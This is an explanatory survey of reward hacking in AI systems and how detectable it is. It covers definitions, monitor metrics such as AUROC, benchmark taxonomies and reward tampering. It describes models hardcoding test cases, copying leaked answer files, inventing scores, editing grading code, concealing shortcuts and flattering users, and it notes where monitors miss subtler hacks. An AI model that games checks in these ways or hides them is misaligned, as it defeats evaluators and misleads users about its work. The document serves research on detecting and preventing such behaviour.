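# How detectable reward hacking is, by type and by complexity of the environment

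## What reward hacking is and how detection is measured

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on the measure its designers use to train or test it, but does not do what the measure stands for. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happened. Training then shifts the agent towards behaviour that earned more reward. OpenAI's beginner's guide, *Key Concepts in RL*, calls the agent's rule for choosing actions its policy. Companies train chatbots in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on an overly flattering version of ChatGPT, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them with a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses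 more likely.

Designers can seldom measure their intended goal, or true reward, directly, so they reward something measurable instead, called a proxy reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which the goal was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and the proxy was the height of the red block's underside. The agent raised the underside by turning the red block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 such cases by then. They call this behaviour specification gaming, which means meeting the literal specification of a task without achieving its purpose. Many researchers use the term as a synonym for reward hacking.

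### A robot paid for visible dirt

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early AI safety research agenda, illustrates reward hacking with a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes and might therefore close its eyes. Similarly, suppose the owner wants dirt removed, but the robot is rewarded for the drop in dirt visible to a camera. Pushing dirt under the rug is quicker than scrubbing, so the robot can hide more dirt in an hour than it could remove, and earn more reward.

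| Policy | Proxy reward (drop in visible dirt) | True reward (dirt removed) |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 8 | 8 |
| Hide the dirt | 10 | 0 |

Training uses only the middle column. A robot that starts out idle and stumbles on cleaning improves by both measures, so its owner has good reason to trust the camera. If it later stumbles on hiding, the proxy rises by another 2 while the dirt removed falls from 8 to 0. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in earlier experiments, where both rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed and the proxy kept rising.

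Skalse and colleagues also gave the first formal definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$, meaning the total reward it collects on average over a run (later rewards may count for less). A proxy is hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

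A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. When the robot switches from cleaning to hiding, the proxy return rises from 8 to 10 and the true return falls from 8 to 0, so its proxy is hackable. Switching from idling to hiding doesn't meet the definition, because the true return stays at 0. A robot that could only idle or hide would therefore have an unhackable proxy in this strict sense. Most people would still call it a hack if that robot scored 10 for an untouched floor, because everyday usage doesn't require the true return to fall.

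The robot can shift gradually from cleaning to hiding dirt. If it cleans on a share $p$ of days and hides dirt on the rest, its expected proxy reward is $10 - 2p$ and its expected true reward is $8p$. Even a small reduction in $p$ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can mix actions in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, and when two linear functions rank policies differently, some change in those frequencies always raises one and lowers the other. If the set of policies is finite, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning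 only two of them is unhackable, because no change in which rooms are cleaned raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together.

They add that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never produce the bad policy. The definition also compares two returns, but someone watching the robot through the camera has only one of them. On camera, hiding the dirt looks the same as cleaning very well. To notice the hack, the owner has to look under the rug or watch the robot lift it.

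(The robot in this example leaves the camera and the scoring program alone. Interfering with those would be reward tampering. A robot that learned the wrong lesson from a correct reward would be a case of goal misgeneralisation.)

### Exploiting a training reward, and gaming a task

"Reward hacking" covers two distinct things that often occur together. In training-reward exploitation, a flawed reward function gives high scores to behaviour the developers did not want, and training reinforces that behaviour. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task set in its prompt, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. A model that is rewarded for cheating on coding tests during training does both.

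Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note both uses of the term and study only behaviour after training. They count an action as a hack if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, similarly notes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that a model under evaluation receives no reward for its score. METR interprets cheating on its tests as a habit that the model learned in training, where cheating was rewarded. This explanation is plausible for the models METR tested but not certain, because task gaming can have other origins.

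OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of training-reward exploitation without task gaming. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models developed a habit of putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, which did not help them cheat on any task. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The source was a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of "goblin", and the habit also spread to answers outside that style.

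The flattering ChatGPT of April 2025 is a more serious case. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The pre-launch checks and trials with a small number of users both looked good, but the trials' measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence that had skewed the training. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway.

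The clearest evidence that task gaming can arise without a flawed training reward comes from *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by including a special case for the wrong test. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests, and it wrote such special cases 28% of the time. The researchers then discarded every hack, checked the remaining honest solutions by hand, and trained the model on them with the urging removed from the prompt. The model hacked more than before on new problems of the same kind. When they trained it on honest solutions with the urging left in, it hacked less.

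The researchers attribute this to the reasoning that accompanied the honest answers. Half of these texts mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them, so training reinforced a preoccupation with the tests along with the correct code. The same data made GPT-4o hack more but lowered the rate in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started high. The researchers say this is almost certainly not why commercial models hack, but the experiment shows that cheating on a task does not prove a model was once rewarded for cheating.

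Nobody can diagnose training-reward exploitation from a single run, because it is a relation between a model's behaviour, the reward function that shaped it, and the developers' goal. A trajectory, the full record of a run with its reasoning, commands, tool outputs and results, contains only the behaviour. A single mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless, and OpenAI found the cause of such mentions only after it had noticed a pattern across many answers and compared how its reward signals scored training outputs with and without the creatures. Conversely, a reader who saw one of GPT-4o-mini's special-cased programs might well blame a faulty reward when there was none.

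Task gaming is usually easier to judge from one trajectory, since the prompt states the task and often describes the check as well. An exception is one of the settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, where a customer service model has instructions to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. A model that games its rating will tend to leave the link out when the customer is angry. A single missing link could just as well be an oversight, so the researchers measure the hack as the difference between the omission rates for angry and friendly customers.

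### Detection as classification

Researchers mostly measure detection by collecting runs labelled as hacks or honest, showing them to a monitor without the labels, and comparing its verdicts with the labels. A monitor is a program, model or person that reads a run and judges whether it contains a hack. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets into a benchmark of this kind. Its monitors are language models that read the task and the response and return a probability of hacking from 0 to 100. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains runs on software and research tasks, and METR's monitors score each run from 0 to 10.

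The monitor flags every run that scores at or above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of hacks that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest runs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them, so either rate means little alone. For example, a monitor that flags every run has a true-positive rate of 100%, but its false-positive rate is also 100%.

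To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of the same technique in medicine, gives two equivalent interpretations. For hacks, AUROC is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen honest run. An AUROC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC is also the average true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%.

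The averaging is where trouble starts. Take 10 hacks and 100 honest runs, with these scores from an imaginary monitor:

| Runs | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant hacks | 4 | 95 |
| Subtle hacks | 6 | 60 |
| Honest runs that look odd | 5 | 90 |
| Ordinary honest runs | 95 | 10 |

The four blatant hacks each outscore all 100 honest runs, and the six subtle ones each outscore 95. That makes 400 + 570 = 970 correct pairs out of 1,000, so the AUROC is 0.97. With a threshold of 50, the monitor catches every hack and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs. If the reviewers can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of honest runs, the threshold has to go above 90, and the monitor misses 6 of the 10 hacks. This barely lowers the AUROC, because the 40% catch rate applies only to false-positive rates below 5%, a twentieth of the range being averaged: $0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 1 = 0.97$.

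Medical statisticians have the same complaint. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* notes that AUROC averages over operating points of little clinical relevance, so many analysts prefer to measure only the part of the area below the highest acceptable false-positive rate. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection in language models, uses AUROC as its main measure but acknowledges that detectors in real use need strict limits on false positives.

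METR's best monitor for reward hacking had an AUROC of 0.96. At a false-positive rate of 5%, about what METR's staff could check by hand during an evaluation, it caught 87% of the hacks. METR sees significant room for improvement where reviewers can accept very few false alarms.

A badly placed threshold can also ruin the results of a monitor that ranks runs fairly well. In tests by Quan and colleagues, GPT-5 Nano had an AUROC of 0.817, the lowest of six models but far better than guessing. It gave high suspicion scores in general, so with the threshold at the midpoint of the scale, it flagged 35% of honest runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with the same instructions and threshold, flagged 2%.

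Pooling runs from several sources can inflate a monitor's AUROC when some sources contain a higher share of hacks than others. For example, one dataset might have 90 hacks and 10 honest runs, and another 10 hacks and 90 honest runs. A monitor that gives every run in the first dataset 80 and every run in the second 20 has an AUROC of 0.5 within each (ties count as half), because it cannot tell hacks from honest runs. Its AUROC on the pooled data is 0.90, only because its scores differ between the datasets. Quan and colleagues therefore also compute AUROC for each source and average the results, which changes which model ranks first. Qwen 3.5 Flash leads narrowly on the pooled figure, 0.962 to 0.960, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite leads on the average, 0.951 to 0.943.

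### How often systems hack, and how often anyone notices

None of these measures gives the frequency of hacking. Frequency is the share of all runs that contain a hack. Detectability is the share of those hacks that a monitor catches at a tolerable false-positive rate. Suppose one model hacks in 100 runs out of 1,000 and a monitor catches half of them, while another hacks in 50 and the monitor catches them all. Both show 50 confirmed hacks. For the same reason a falling count can mean that a model hacks less, or that it hacks more subtly. METR warns that developers who penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it may get the subtler hacks. (Frequency matters for monitoring in another way too, since it affects what share of the flags turn out to be false.)

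Published hacking rates often count only the hacks that were discovered. METR found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of its two main task suites, and noted that it may have missed some. For a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, METR could compare two detection methods. It inspected suspiciously high scores, and it had a language model read the transcripts. Both methods caught two of the five known hacks, the language model alone caught two, and score inspection alone caught one. If the methods missed hacks independently, the standard estimate from wildlife counts (4 × 3 / 2) would put the true number at about six. The numbers are tiny, and independence is doubtful because both methods catch blatant hacks more easily, which would make six too low.

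The same caution applies to METR's finding that hacking was over 43 times as common on RE-Bench, its suite of AI research tasks, as on HCAST. METR suggests several reasons, including that the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. But METR also searched some RE-Bench tasks more thoroughly, which may explain some of the gap. After high scores exposed hacks in three RE-Bench task families, its staff read every run in those families and found far more hacks, many of them failed attempts. On HCAST, they relied on a language model to pick out suspicious runs.

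Experimenters can avoid the problem by building tasks in which hacks can be counted without judgement. In the coding settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, one unit test expects a wrong answer, so any program that passes all the tests has gamed the task. They found that reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the hacking rate across their settings by between 32% and 170% in four pairs of open models. These figures measure how often models hack, not how often a monitor catches them. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets both the true reward and the flawed one. In its simplest task, the intended goal is to stay within a word limit, but training rewards responses that exceed it. The experimenters can therefore label every response by its word count and measure a monitor's performance separately.

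Detection benchmarks are not built to measure how often models hack. Quan and colleagues balanced hacks against honest runs, adding honest examples where a source lacked them. MALT contains 103 hacks that models committed without being prompted to, which METR's staff found by looking for odd scores and searching for words such as "cheating". METR says the share of hacks in the dataset is not a meaningful measure of how often models hack.

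## How reward hacking is divided into types

Researchers who build detection benchmarks classify hacks in different ways. If an agent finds the expected answers in a stray file and submits them, one benchmark labels this leakage and another labels it evaluation gaming. If the agent also invents intermediate steps to hide where the answers came from, the second benchmark may label it deception instead. Some of this disagreement is only about names. The rest arises because some researchers classify hacks by where the flaw lies, some by why the proxy stopped tracking the goal, and others by what the agent did.

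### Where the flaw lies

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes reward gaming from reward tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function that mistakenly gives a high reward to unwanted behaviour. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. It might corrupt the human feedback that trains a reward model (a program that learns from people's judgements how to score behaviour), the observations the model scores, the model's code, or the memory that stores the reward. Designers can in principle fix reward gaming by making the reward function more accurate, while tampering may require better protection of the software, hardware and feedback.

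In 2018, Leike and colleagues considered the existing examples of tampering somewhat contrived. In one example, an agent could in theory raise its own score in the video game Super Mario World by exploiting a flaw that lets players run arbitrary code from inside the game. Tampering has since become much easier to attempt, because many language-model agents can edit files in the same workspace as the tests that grade them.

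*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from AI research, distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints. Its example of a flawed signal is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained to maximize those points circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored on average 20% more than human players.

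Dharna and colleagues' example of a loose environment comes from the strategy game StarCraft II. Researchers were training agents to command small armies, and the rewards were rising as expected, but the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI, a competent player, then took over the fighting. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI could not step in. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the researchers had penalised the agents for the takeover instead, the same behaviour would have counted as a case of flawed rewards. The type therefore depends on which fix the researchers chose, and a recording of the battle would not show that.

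The two divisions also group cases differently. The StarCraft agents did not interfere with how the reward was computed, so in Leike and colleagues' terms they were gaming the reward, although the weakness was in the environment. A simulated robot hand is harder to classify. People judged from video whether it was grasping an object, and it learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a case of flawed reward signals. Leike and colleagues count interference with the reward model's observations as tampering, so under a strict reading of their definition, the hand's behavior could also be called tampering.

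Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, put camera-angle tricks in the same class as reward tampering. They have four classes:

- Feature-level hacks exaggerate surface traits that earn high scores, such as length or politeness.
- Representation-level hacks skip the work, for instance by attaching made-up reasoning to a guessed answer.
- Evaluator-level hacks exploit the blind spots of whoever or whatever is judging.
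- Environment-level hacks alter the tools, logs, tests or cameras that the judge relies on.

Wang and colleagues expect models to move from the first level to the last as they become more capable. But the levels are a poor guide to how serious the reward hacking is. For example, the flattering ChatGPT of April 2025 would be at the lowest level.

### Why the proxy stops tracking the goal

Economists and AI researchers have long discussed proxy failure as Goodhart's law, usually summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens, using the term "regulator" for whoever sets the measure.

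- **Regressional:** the measure is the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects high scores also selects lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- **Extremal:** selection pushes the system into extreme conditions, where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
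- **Causal:** the regulator's own action breaks the link between measure and goal.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, with goals of its own, breaks the link. The standard (perhaps legendary) case is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

The regressional variant is the mildest, as a little algebra shows. Let the measure be $M = G + \varepsilon$, where the goal $G$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed around zero. The expected true value of something that scores $m$ is then

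$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, m,$$

where $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the variances of goal and noise. If these are equal, a score of 4 is worth 2 on average and a score of 6 is worth 3. The score exaggerates, but higher scores still mean better results on average. Noise of this kind therefore cannot explain a true reward that falls while the proxy rises, as happens when the cleaning robot starts to hide dirt. That takes one of the other three variants.

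*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a causal example close to everyday chatbot training. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting answers by those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

Whether a case is causal or adversarial Goodhart depends on who is acting. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who changes students' grades. If the teacher is the regulator, this is causal Goodhart, because the regulator has set the measure directly without affecting what the students learned. If the teacher works under somebody else's measure, it is adversarial Goodhart. An AI system that edits its own grading function is hard to classify for the same reason. The same edit is causal if the model is merely the instrument of its designers' optimisation, and adversarial if the model counts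 as an agent with its own goals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the adversarial label for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and considers the models it studied too weak to do so.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. This is a fair complaint when it comes to detection, because almost anything a language-model agent does to raise its score can fall into that category. The four variants are more useful for designing rewards than for reading trajectories.

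### Working lists for language-model agents

Benchmark builders need labels that they can attach to individual runs, so their lists mostly describe acts.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, uses six categories for agents with access to files and a command line:

- Leakage is taking answers from information that lies near the task but outside its specification.
- Tampering is changing the code or settings that the evaluation relies on.
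- Sequence manipulation is skipping or faking required steps.
- Proxy gaming is satisfying a shallow check of the output, or optimising a stand-in for the real objective.
- Special-casing is fitting the visible checks without solving the general problem.
- Denial of evaluation is crashing or stalling the grader to escape a bad score.

Fixed rules assign these labels based on the commands an agent ran, the files it read and changed, and any difference between the results it submitted and those the grader recomputes. A run can receive several labels, and a precedence rule determines the main one. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50 MB log for certain identifiers, which takes an honest agent about eight steps. Instead, o3 found a file of grading data that listed the identifiers and copied them in two steps. The answer was correct, so Thaman counts the run as both a success and a leakage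 exploit.

Quan and colleagues also have six categories in RH-Detect, but only some resemble Thaman's. Output style gaming covers padding, keywords and formatting. Sycophancy means agreeing with users regardless of the facts. Evaluation gaming means passing an automated check without a genuine solution. Environment exploitation means interfering with the surrounding infrastructure, for example by changing a time limit, while reward tampering means modifying the scoring code itself. Deception covers agents that conceal what they did or how they got a result.

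*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,632 hacks of command-line tasks into eleven overlapping categories. Each trajectory falls into about 1.8 categories on average.

| Category in Terminal Wrench | Trajectories | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Passes the tests with no real logic |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | Fabricates the expected output |
| Constraint loophole | 849 | Keeps the letter of the specification and violates its intent |
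| Structural extraction | 529 | Reads the verifier's code or the answer key |
| Binary hijacking | 428 | Replaces or patches system tools or libraries |
| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | Uses a trivially simple method that happens to pass |
| Mutable input tampering | 322 | Changes shared state through a side channel |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | Adds unused code to satisfy an automatic code check |
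| Metric spoofing | 236 | Manipulates timers, counters or scoring |
| Security downgrading | 80 | Weakens security while reporting compliance |
| Deceptive rationalisation | 38 | Presents the exploit as legitimate |

Bercovich and colleagues' prompt told the models to look for ways past the verifier, so these counts don't show what agents do without that instruction.

The most detailed list belongs to TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding conversations, of which 249 are honest. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, define 54 subtypes in ten groups, which they arrange by the target of the hack:

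| Target | Groups |
|---|---|
| The test suite | Test modification, test case targeting, coverage gaming |
| The quality of the solution | Degenerate implementations, complexity gaming, style manipulation |
| Sources of information | Information leakage, tool abuse |
| The running system | Runtime manipulation, timing and resource exploitation |

They also distinguish more broadly between syntactic and semantic hacks. Syntactic hacks manipulate the checking process, for example by editing the tests, recognising particular test inputs, or exploiting the timing of the evaluation. Semantic hacks subvert the purpose of a requirement. For example, a programmer asked for well-documented code might write long comments that contain no information. Syntactic hacks tend to leave recognisable patterns in the code, but a reader has to know what a requirement was for to spot a semantic hack. Deshpande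 and colleagues found that language models were better at identifying syntactic hacks.

The distinction between syntactic and semantic hacks is less clear for subtypes. Storing the expected output for each test input is test case targeting, a syntactic hack. Embedding specific numbers in a program without deriving them is a degenerate implementation, a semantic hack. A single line of code could be both, and about 39% of the instances in TRACE involve more than one type of hack.

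The types above all concern agents that write code or run commands. *HARVE* (2026) covers reward models that score written answers. It includes categories missing from the coding lists, such as legal answers padded with Latin maxims, invented citations, reasoning slanted towards the outcome the user prefers, and strong answers to a question other than the one asked.

### Five cases under eight schemes

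The next table classifies five hacks under each scheme. Italics mark placements that the researchers don't state but that follow from their published definitions.

| Scheme | Editing a grading function | Copying a leaked answer file | Hardcoding known test cases | Padding an essay | Flattering a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues | Reward tampering | *Reward gaming* | *Reward gaming* | *Reward gaming* | *Reward gaming* |
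| Dharna and colleagues | *Loose environment* | *Loose environment* | *Flawed reward* | *Flawed reward* | *Flawed reward* |
| Wang and colleagues | Environment level | *Representation level* | *Representation level* | Feature level | Feature level |
| Manheim and Garrabrant | *Adversarial* | *Adversarial* | *Adversarial* | *Adversarial* | *Adversarial* |
| Thaman | Tampering | Leakage | Special-casing | *Proxy gaming* | No category |
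| Quan and colleagues | Reward tampering | Evaluation gaming | Evaluation gaming | Output style gaming | Sycophancy |
| Bercovich and colleagues | *Metric spoofing* | Structural extraction | *Output spoofing* | No category | No category |
| Deshpande and colleagues | *Test modification (syntactic)* | *Information leakage (semantic)* | Test case targeting (syntactic) | Style manipulation (semantic), for code only | No category |

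The schemes agree most on how to classify editing a grading function, but they disagree on similar acts. Quan and colleagues classify changes to a test file as evaluation gaming and changes to a grading function as reward tampering. Thaman calls both tampering. In much coding work the tests are the grading function, so an agent that rewrites them to pass has also tampered with its reward in Leike and colleagues' sense. Quan and colleagues count extending a time limit as environment exploitation, while Deshpande and colleagues count it as test modification. Detection rates for "tampering" from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared without checking which acts each benchmark includes.

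The schemes differ more over how to classify copying leaked answers. Quan and colleagues group it with hardcoding, since both produce a passing output without a genuine solution, while Deshpande and colleagues put the two on opposite sides of their main divide. Classification is also harder when an agent conceals the copying. In one of Quan and colleagues' examples, an agent playing the word game Wordle reads the answer from a file and then makes up plausible guesses. They label this deception, and because each item in their benchmark has only one category, it isn't also labeled evaluation gaming. In *Terminal Wrench*, a trajectory could be labeled for both the copying and the concealment.

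The three lists for coding agents omit flattery, a reasonable choice for tasks that a program grades. But reward hacking rates from those benchmarks therefore exclude some of the most common hacks of ordinary chatbots. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that anyone who reports a hacking rate also state the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, whether the model could inspect the tests or the scoring code, and whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole.

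### Hard cases

Some runs are difficult because people disagree about whether they contain a hack at all.

Take a puzzle that asks for a three-digit number satisfying several conditions. An agent could reason its way to the number, or it could write a loop that tries all 900 candidates. If the user wants the number, the loop is a sensible method. If the puzzle is there to test deduction, the loop defeats its purpose. The answer and the recorded commands are identical in both cases, so only the task's instructions can settle the matter. Deshpande and colleagues' definition of algorithmic inefficiency has the condition built in. A slow method is a hack when a faster one is "required and achievable". (If the agent runs a similar loop against a password that protects the answer file, it has crossed a boundary, whatever the puzzle was for.)

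A crude solution that passes is harder to classify. Suppose the task is to write a forecasting program whose error stays below a limit, and the agent submits one that repeats yesterday's figure. Bercovich and colleagues would call this algorithmic simplification. Running the program on fresh data helps a good deal. If the error stays below the limit, the user has got what they asked for, and the limit was perhaps too generous. If the error rises above the limit, the program fits Thaman's special-casing category, which includes partial solutions that pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones. An honest programmer's solution would also fit this category if it failed the hidden tests because of an oversight.

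Deshpande and colleagues read their detectors' verdicts and found that the models tended to dismiss degenerate implementations as poor engineering, which the benchmark scored as misses. The TRACE definitions refer to "deliberately" inefficient solutions and "deliberately" ignoring edge cases, but the conversations were written by another model, which was instructed to make the assistant appear to act "without realizing the consequence or problem with it". Three software engineers then checked the results, so the hacks are not arbitrary. But when such a conversation shows only clumsy code, a detector has little evidence that the clumsiness was deliberate.

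Users would welcome some loopholes. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, that broke the conventions human players learn and helped it win the game. Leike and colleagues cite this as the kind of creative solution that designers have to distinguish from undesired loopholes. This case is easy because the move was legal and the goal was to win. Dharna and colleagues describe a less clear case, in which researchers wanted a simulated two-legged robot to discover varied ways of moving and removed the rule that ended a trial when its torso dropped too low. The robot fell over and glided along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues list this as an exploited environment, but the researchers had removed the rule to see what would emerge, while an engineer who needed a walking robot would have called the same motion a failure.

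A user's approval doesn't show that the agent was honest, because the user may not have noticed a hack. For example, a user who is pleased that the tests now finish may not know that the agent only raised the time limit. In some TRACE conversations, the user misses a hack and thanks the agent, and detectors then often wrongly cite this approval as proof of honesty. A better test is whether the user would still approve after reading the full trajectory, but a monitor has to guess whether they would.

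### Whose intentions count

Every definition of reward hacking refers to the goal that the designers or users intended. Whether the agent must also intend to cheat is a separate question.

Intent matters because an agent that knowingly cheats is more worrying than one that does so by mistake, and the two call for different remedies. But making intent part of the definition would exclude many of the standard examples. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that played the dungeon game NetHack for points and stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of pursuing the game's goal. They write that these agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". The same was true of the agent steering the boat in CoastRunners. A company that wants to find flaws in its training rewards needs to catch such behaviour whether or not the model has anything resembling an intent to cheat.

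A detector of intentional hacking would also need far more evidence. It would have to show that the agent knew the action went against the user's wishes, and that it acted on that knowledge rather than by mistake. Suppose two agents write the same program, which fails on empty inputs. One wrote beforehand that it could skip empty inputs because the tests never use them, and the other wrote no reasoning. The first program is a deliberate hack and the second may be an oversight, but the two would be indistinguishable if the first agent's reasoning were deleted. This also makes such a detector hard to test against a determined opponent. If the opponent removes every sign of intent from a trajectory, human reviewers can't label it confidently either, so nobody can tell whether the detector missed an intentional hack.

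Even explicit reasoning can be ambiguous. In one of Thaman's tasks, the open model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. It read the program that checked submissions, saw that the program never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file along with invented scores. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". A reviewer looking for an admission of cheating could miss this, but Thaman's rules catch it because the submitted scores don't match the ones the grader recomputes.

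The most workable approach is to leave the agent's intent out of the definition and separately record concealment, which a reviewer can often verify. If an agent reports that it deduced an answer but the log shows that it read the answer from a file, the report is false, whatever the agent intended.

### The distinctions that matter for detection

Three properties of a hack determine what a monitor has to do, and none of the schemes is organised around them.

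The first is whether the agent crossed a stated boundary. If the instructions put the grading code off limits, a record of changed files shows whether the agent edited it. Leaked answers are less clear-cut, because often nobody has forbidden the agent to read the file containing them. Thaman's prompts gave agents the task, the inputs and the required outputs without mentioning the grading data, and the benchmark counted any reading of that data as leakage. When Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand, three were false alarms, and in all three the agent had listed the contents of a folder but made no use of them.

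Detection also depends on whether someone can recompute the right result. Reviewers can use hidden test data to catch hardcoded answers and invented scores without reading the agent's reasoning. This doesn't catch o3's copied identifiers, because they were correct. A reviewer can check for flattery by this method when the user is wrong about a fact, but can hardly do so when the user has asked for an opinion of a poem.

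Finally, if the label depends on what the agent knew or intended, the monitor needs the agent's reasoning, or at least the agent's account of its work to compare with the log.

A single category can include hacks that need different evidence to detect. Quan and colleagues' evaluation gaming category includes edited tests, which a record of file changes would reveal; stolen answer keys, which show up in a record of files read; and hardcoded outputs, which fail on new inputs. The category's detection rate is an average over all of these. Output style gaming is more uniform but gives a monitor less evidence. A padded essay breaks no stated rule, there is no correct essay to compare it with, and nothing about the padding is hidden.

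## Reward tampering and the records it leaves

An agent that rewrites its own grading code is much easier to catch than one that pads an essay. It has to change something its designers meant it to leave alone, and computers keep good records of changes. The difference is smaller when the reward depends on sensors or on people's opinions.

### What an agent can tamper with

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides reward tampering into interference with the reward function itself, with the feedback people use to train or correct it, and with the information it receives.

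- **The reward function.** In an experiment from 1954, researchers implanted electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats pressed the button that triggered them so compulsively that they forgot to eat and sleep. A program that overwrites its own score does much the same.
- **The feedback.** A hypothetical agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer. It works out how to write an update of its own, which installs a reward function that always pays the maximum.
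- **The inputs.** A hypothetical self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. It stops driving.

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world to make this precise. The agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area, and its reward is

$$R = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

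The designers want diamonds and no rocks in the goal area, so they intend $\theta_{\text{diamond}} = 1$ and $\theta_{\text{rock}} = -1$. With one diamond and two rocks there, the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. But the agent can walk onto a square that switches $\theta_{\text{rock}}$ to 1, which raises the reward for the same objects to 1 + 2 = 3. In another version, the agent can't tamper with the formula, but the formula counts the diamonds in the agent's camera view, and the agent can add fake diamonds to that view.

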